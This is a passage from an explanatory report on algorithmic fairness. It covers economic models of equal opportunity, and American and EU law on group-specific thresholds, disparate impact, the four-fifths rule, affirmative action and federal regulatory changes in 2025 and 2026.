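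The regular group always loses in this model. Fu and colleagues prove, for one assumed cost of effort, that the protected group also loses when accepting its members is risky enough for the firm. They also find that the firm makes less effort under equal opportunity even if the rule leads more people in the protected group to become qualified.

The two arguments concern different kinds of improvement. In Population Two, perfect information about group A, the better-predicted group, would be worth 90 units to a college with no fairness rule and 80 to one bound by equal opportunity. As calculated earlier, better information about group B is worth more to a college bound by the rule. Equal opportunity therefore gives a college more reason to close an information gap and less reason to widen it. The firm Fu and colleagues describe can't study the protected group separately, so it can't make the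 investment that the rule rewards most. A lender that can collect extra data on people with thin credit files is closer to the situation Hardt and colleagues had in mind.

Fu and colleagues offer evidence for their starting assumption that information gaps exist. On 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, their best algorithm was correct for 73% of men and 65% of women. However, they did not observe any firm reducing its effort because of a fairness rule.

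### Changing what a decision is worth

If people respond to incentives, an institution can also influence their behavior by changing the size of the reward. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty use this to avoid the conflict between equalized odds and equal precision, which arises only when base rates differ. The institution first equalizes both error rates across groups, using lotteries where necessary. It then sets the stakes for each group, such as the size of a fine or benefit, so that the same share of each group becomes qualified.

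Suppose that becoming qualified costs everyone in group B twice as much as their counterparts in group A. If the college accepts everyone who passes, 80 people in group A and 40 in group B become qualified, and precision is 90% in group A and 60% in group B. If a scholarship doubles the value of a place for group B, the incentive for its members to become qualified rises to $10,000, and 80 of them do. The two groups then have equal error rates and precision, but acceptance brings a larger reward to members of group B.

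Penn and Patty prove that if one group's costs of complying are higher throughout the range, the two groups comply at equal rates only when they face different stakes. If that group's costs are higher in some parts of the range and lower in others, the same stakes can produce equal compliance. In one of their examples, a strong enough common incentive brings 84% of each group to comply with a requirement. In another, compliance is equal only if the institution rewards people for not complying, and it falls to 16% in both groups.

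These theorems require equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, because incentives depend on the difference between the two. They also assume that people respond by becoming qualified. Applicants may instead learn to look qualified, for example by training for the test alone, which leaves base rates unchanged. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Estornell and colleagues that when applicants game their records this way, a rule designed to be fair can produce a larger gap between groups than a rule with no fairness constraint.

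## Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful

Institutions usually achieve equal opportunity by setting a different threshold for each group. American law allows this for some groups and restricts it for others. A college may hold city and rural applicants to different thresholds, because where someone went to school is not a protected characteristic. If the college lowered its threshold for black applicants, a court would probably treat this as affirmative action.

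### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A group-specific threshold raises a problem of disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A single threshold can raise a problem of disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group and that the institution cannot justify.

The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds governments and forbids only intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers, also forbids some unintentional discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black applicants.

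Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, describes how a claim proceeds in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
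3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The 1991 law also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This is the clearest obstacle to using the equal opportunity rule in hiring, since group-specific thresholds are almost exactly what the law forbids. The general ban on disparate treatment would still apply even if a score computed from CVs did not count as a test, as an employer might argue.

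The rules against disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because using them would have meant promoting no black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted because of race without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

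### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted a rough test for disparate impact in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). They generally treat a group's acceptance rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group:

acceptance rate of the group / highest acceptance rate of any group < 0.8

The rule only identifies practices that need a justification, and agencies may also act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant. The rule compares acceptance rates, not true positive rates, so its results can contradict those of equal opportunity. The table shows the rule's results for the city and rural applicants and for Population Two, with no limit on places.

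| Example | True positive rates | Acceptance rates | Ratio | Passes the four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and rural applicants, equal opportunity | 75% and 75% | 50% and 36% | 72% | No |
| Population Two, single threshold of 0.5 | 92% and 60% | 60% and 50% | 83% | Yes |
| Population Two, equal opportunity | 92% and 92% | 60% and 90% | 67% | No |

In Population Two, the single threshold passes the test even though qualified people in group B are much less likely to be accepted than those in group A. Equal opportunity removes that gap but fails the test, this time because of group A's low acceptance rate. Group A could complain even if it were the majority, since the Office of Legal Counsel reads *Griggs* as protecting majority and minority groups alike. If precision is the same in both groups, equal opportunity passes only when the lower base rate is at least 80% of the higher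 one.

### What the Harvard decision settled

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to Deborah Hellman's article *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, the Court found that the universities' interests in diversity were too hard to measure, that their methods did not fit those interests, and that their policies relied on stereotypes and harmed applicants they did not favor. The Court still allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

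The decision applies to public universities through the Equal Protection Clause and to private ones that take federal money through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It expressly left military academies aside, and its consequences differ in other fields:

- **Employment:** The Court did not interpret Title VII. Justice Neil Gorsuch linked its wording to that of Title VI in a separate opinion, which does not bind other courts.
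- **Credit:** The Court did not consider the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which already bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex.
- **Public benefits:** The Equal Protection Clause binds the agencies that run these programmes. In July 2023, a federal court in Tennessee relied partly on the Harvard decision when it stopped a small-business programme from presuming that members of certain minorities were disadvantaged.

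Part of the Court's reasoning depends on scarcity. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that admissions are zero-sum, so a benefit for some applicants necessarily disadvantages others. This argument is weaker for a lender with ample funds, but the objection to classifying people by race remains.

### Correction or preference

Legal scholars disagree about whether adjusting an algorithm by group counts as a preference. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that courts should first ask whether an adjustment discriminates against anyone, and apply the strict rules on affirmative action only if it does. Suppose an employer finds that its training data contain too few black workers and collects more data on them. The employer has taken race into account, but white applicants were not entitled to be judged by the faulty model. Kim accepts that some adjustments discriminate, and separate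 thresholds are an obvious candidate.

Hellman's "Measuring Algorithmic Fairness" defends a more direct use of race. She argues that the law does not forbid every racial classification inside an algorithm, which leaves room for her proposal to use race to determine which other facts a model uses. Her argument supports making scores more accurate, but it does not by itself justify different thresholds for different groups.

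Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang reach the opposite conclusion about current doctrine in *Affirmative Algorithms*, although they support efforts to correct bias. They compare equal opportunity with the admissions system that the Supreme Court rejected in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), where the University of Michigan gave minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. A threshold 20 points lower would have had the same effect. On the same day, the Court upheld the admissions policy of the university's law school, which considered race without assigning it points, but an algorithm has to give every factor a definite weight.

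Better prediction is also a weak legal defence for group-specific thresholds. Ho and Xiang cite *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court rejected a higher drinking age for men, even though police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. The Court also ruled against a pension plan that charged women more because women live longer on average.

The argument that group-aware adjustment corrects a measurement is strongest when the scores are wrong. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the committee underrates every minority candidate, so raising those candidates' scores makes the scores more accurate. In Population One, the scores are calibrated within groups, yet equal opportunity requires a lower threshold for group B. A defender of the lower threshold has to appeal to the unequal chances of selection that qualified people would otherwise face, because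 the scores contain no error to correct.

### Affirmative action as a legal defence

Jason Bent accepts in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that a race-aware fairness constraint is a form of affirmative action, but argues that employers may be able to defend it on that basis. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a private company's plan to reserve half the places on a training programme for black workers. Such plans must respond to a "manifest imbalance" in the workforce, avoid unnecessary harm to other workers, and be temporary.

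The *Weber* defence could give an employer a better legal argument for quotas than for equal opportunity, even though quotas depart further from individual scores. A temporary reserve of training places resembles the plan that the Court approved, whereas separate cutoffs on a test have been explicitly banned since 1991.

Ho and Xiang look instead to cases about government contracts. Courts have let governments favour minority-owned firms, for instance by accepting somewhat higher bids from them, when there was strong evidence that the government had contributed to past discrimination. A university might use the same reasoning if it found that its preference for the children of alumni had disadvantaged minority applicants by an average of 20 points. It could then give those applicants a 20-point bonus as a remedy.

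Ho and Xiang admit that this defence would leave much discrimination without a remedy, because an institution often cannot trace a disparity to its own conduct. The defence also fits equal opportunity poorly. The size of the remedy must match the harm the institution caused, but the size of the adjustment under equal opportunity depends on the groups' score distributions, so the two would match only by coincidence.

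### Group data in training but not in use

A third position is that an institution may use group data to build a model as long as the model does not use a person's group to decide their case. Everyone with the same record then gets the same score. Zhu, whose shared score is a colour-blind rule of this kind, notes that many legal scholars consider such rules compatible with equal protection. He adds that it is unclear whether the Supreme Court would accept the indirect use of race in training.

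Ho and Xiang think such models carry less legal risk but can be less accurate and less fair. In their example, minority students avoid optional computer science courses because they feel unwelcome there. The number of courses taken then predicts job performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority. A model that cannot use a person's group when scoring them has to give the courses the same weight for everyone, so it underrates strong minority candidates.

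The legal dispute is mainly about purpose. In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, Hellman argues that equal protection separately prohibits treating people differently by race and intending to harm them. A university that guarantees places to the top tenth of every high school to enrol more minority students does neither. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, training a model to equalize acceptance rates by race would be unlawful, but training it to make more accurate predictions for everyone could be lawful.

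The Supreme Court has not decided whether a school may adopt race-neutral admissions criteria in order to change its racial balance. In 2024, it declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school accused of doing so, which left in place the lower court's decision in favour of the school board.

An institution also has more freedom before it applies a model than afterwards. Nachbar argues in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* that rejecting a poor algorithm and adopting a new one are separate decisions, subject to different legal requirements. Ho and Xiang point out that New Haven's firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam that the city discarded, while applicants seldom rely on a particular algorithm in this way. The Court did not object to the exam designers' efforts to avoid bias, which included surveying a disproportionate number of minority firefighters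 about the job.

Neutral methods may achieve less than direct ones. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, cite research on California, which replaced race-based admissions preferences with guaranteed places for top students from each area. Fewer students from under-represented minorities completed degrees after the change, and their later wages fell. Gorsuch, however, wrote that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix if it gave poorer applicants half the advantage it gives recruited athletes and stopped favouring the children of donors, alumni and staff.

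### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order's title refers to restoring "equality of opportunity", which here means treating people as individuals without regard to group. Equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it usually requires the group-specific treatment that the order opposes.

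The order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and most of the main agencies have since gone further:

- **Federally funded programmes:** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
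- **Credit:** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule in April 2026 that removes disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule took effect in July.
- **Consumer protection:** The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

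The credit rule also restricts affirmative action. Lenders could previously run special programmes for groups with poor access to credit. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the rule prohibits or limits using race, sex or religion to choose whom such programmes serve. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeking to overturn the rule.

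In employment, the main document is a June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Employers would only need to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related.

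The opinion also requires workers to prove that an alternative would serve the employer just as well, including in cost, which would be difficult for algorithms. Equal opportunity reduced the profit of Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender by 7.2%. A comparable loss in hiring would probably disqualify it as an alternative, even if separate thresholds were lawful. A worker would need to find another model that narrows the gap without group-specific thresholds, costs no more and predicts just as well.

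The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans three weeks later (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*). By October 2026, it had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring practices (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). That description fits the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

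None of this repeals the law Congress passed in 1991. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. Former EEOC leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped checking its acceptance rates could still lose a private lawsuit.

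Recent Supreme Court decisions have nevertheless moved towards the administration's position. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that majority-group workers need no extra evidence to bring a disparate-treatment claim. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel applies the reasoning in *Callais* to Title VII, but that case concerned electoral districts. The Court has not decided whether disparate-impact liability in employment is constitutional.

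### State laws on automated decisions

Some states and cities have extended disparate-impact rules to algorithms while the federal government has retreated from such rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias.

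New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio. None of these laws requires equal true positive rates.

State law cannot authorize an employer to do what Title VII forbids. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, did not treat using a system solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity as discrimination. Even that exception would not have protected an employer that used a different cutoff for each race to choose among those applicants. The 2025 executive order also asked the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* explains.

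### Positive action in the European Union

European Union law permits some preferences, called positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a Bremen law that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in areas of public employment where women were under-represented. EU rules allowed measures to promote equal opportunity, but the court thought that Bremen had instead imposed an equal result by guaranteeing women priority.

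Two years later, in *Marschall*, the court accepted a similar law from North Rhine-Westphalia. That law let an employer choose the man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for women, so every candidate received an individual assessment. The court observed that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have the same chances, because employers may hold stereotypes about women's working lives.

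Both cases concerned candidates with equal qualifications. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one. A lower threshold for women would often have the same effect, so EU law accepts group membership as a tie-breaker more readily than group-specific thresholds. An employer could still argue that a biased test had understated the women's qualifications.

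EU law also regulates the data that an institution needs to check for bias. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This exception does not make it lawful to apply different thresholds to different groups.

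### The objection to each rule

| Rule | Main objection in American law | Main objection in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, with a score that ignores group | Disparate impact, if acceptance rates differ and the institution cannot justify the score | Indirect discrimination, unless the score is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| Equal opportunity through group-specific thresholds | Disparate treatment and, in hiring, the ban on different cutoff scores | Preference for a candidate with a lower score, as in *Abrahamsson* |
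| Quota | Disparate treatment, unless a private employer's plan meets the conditions in *Weber* | Automatic priority, as in *Kalanke* |
| Model trained with group data but applied without it | Intentional discrimination, if a court objects to the purpose of changing the racial balance | Restrictions on the use of sensitive data |

The first row covers only scores that ignore group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel's diabetes example shows that a score sometimes has to include race to mean the same thing for everyone. An employer or lender that used race in this way would apply one threshold to all applicants but could still face a claim of disparate treatment, because two people of different races with otherwise identical records would get different scores. American law therefore also restricts the most accurate way to apply one standard to everyone.
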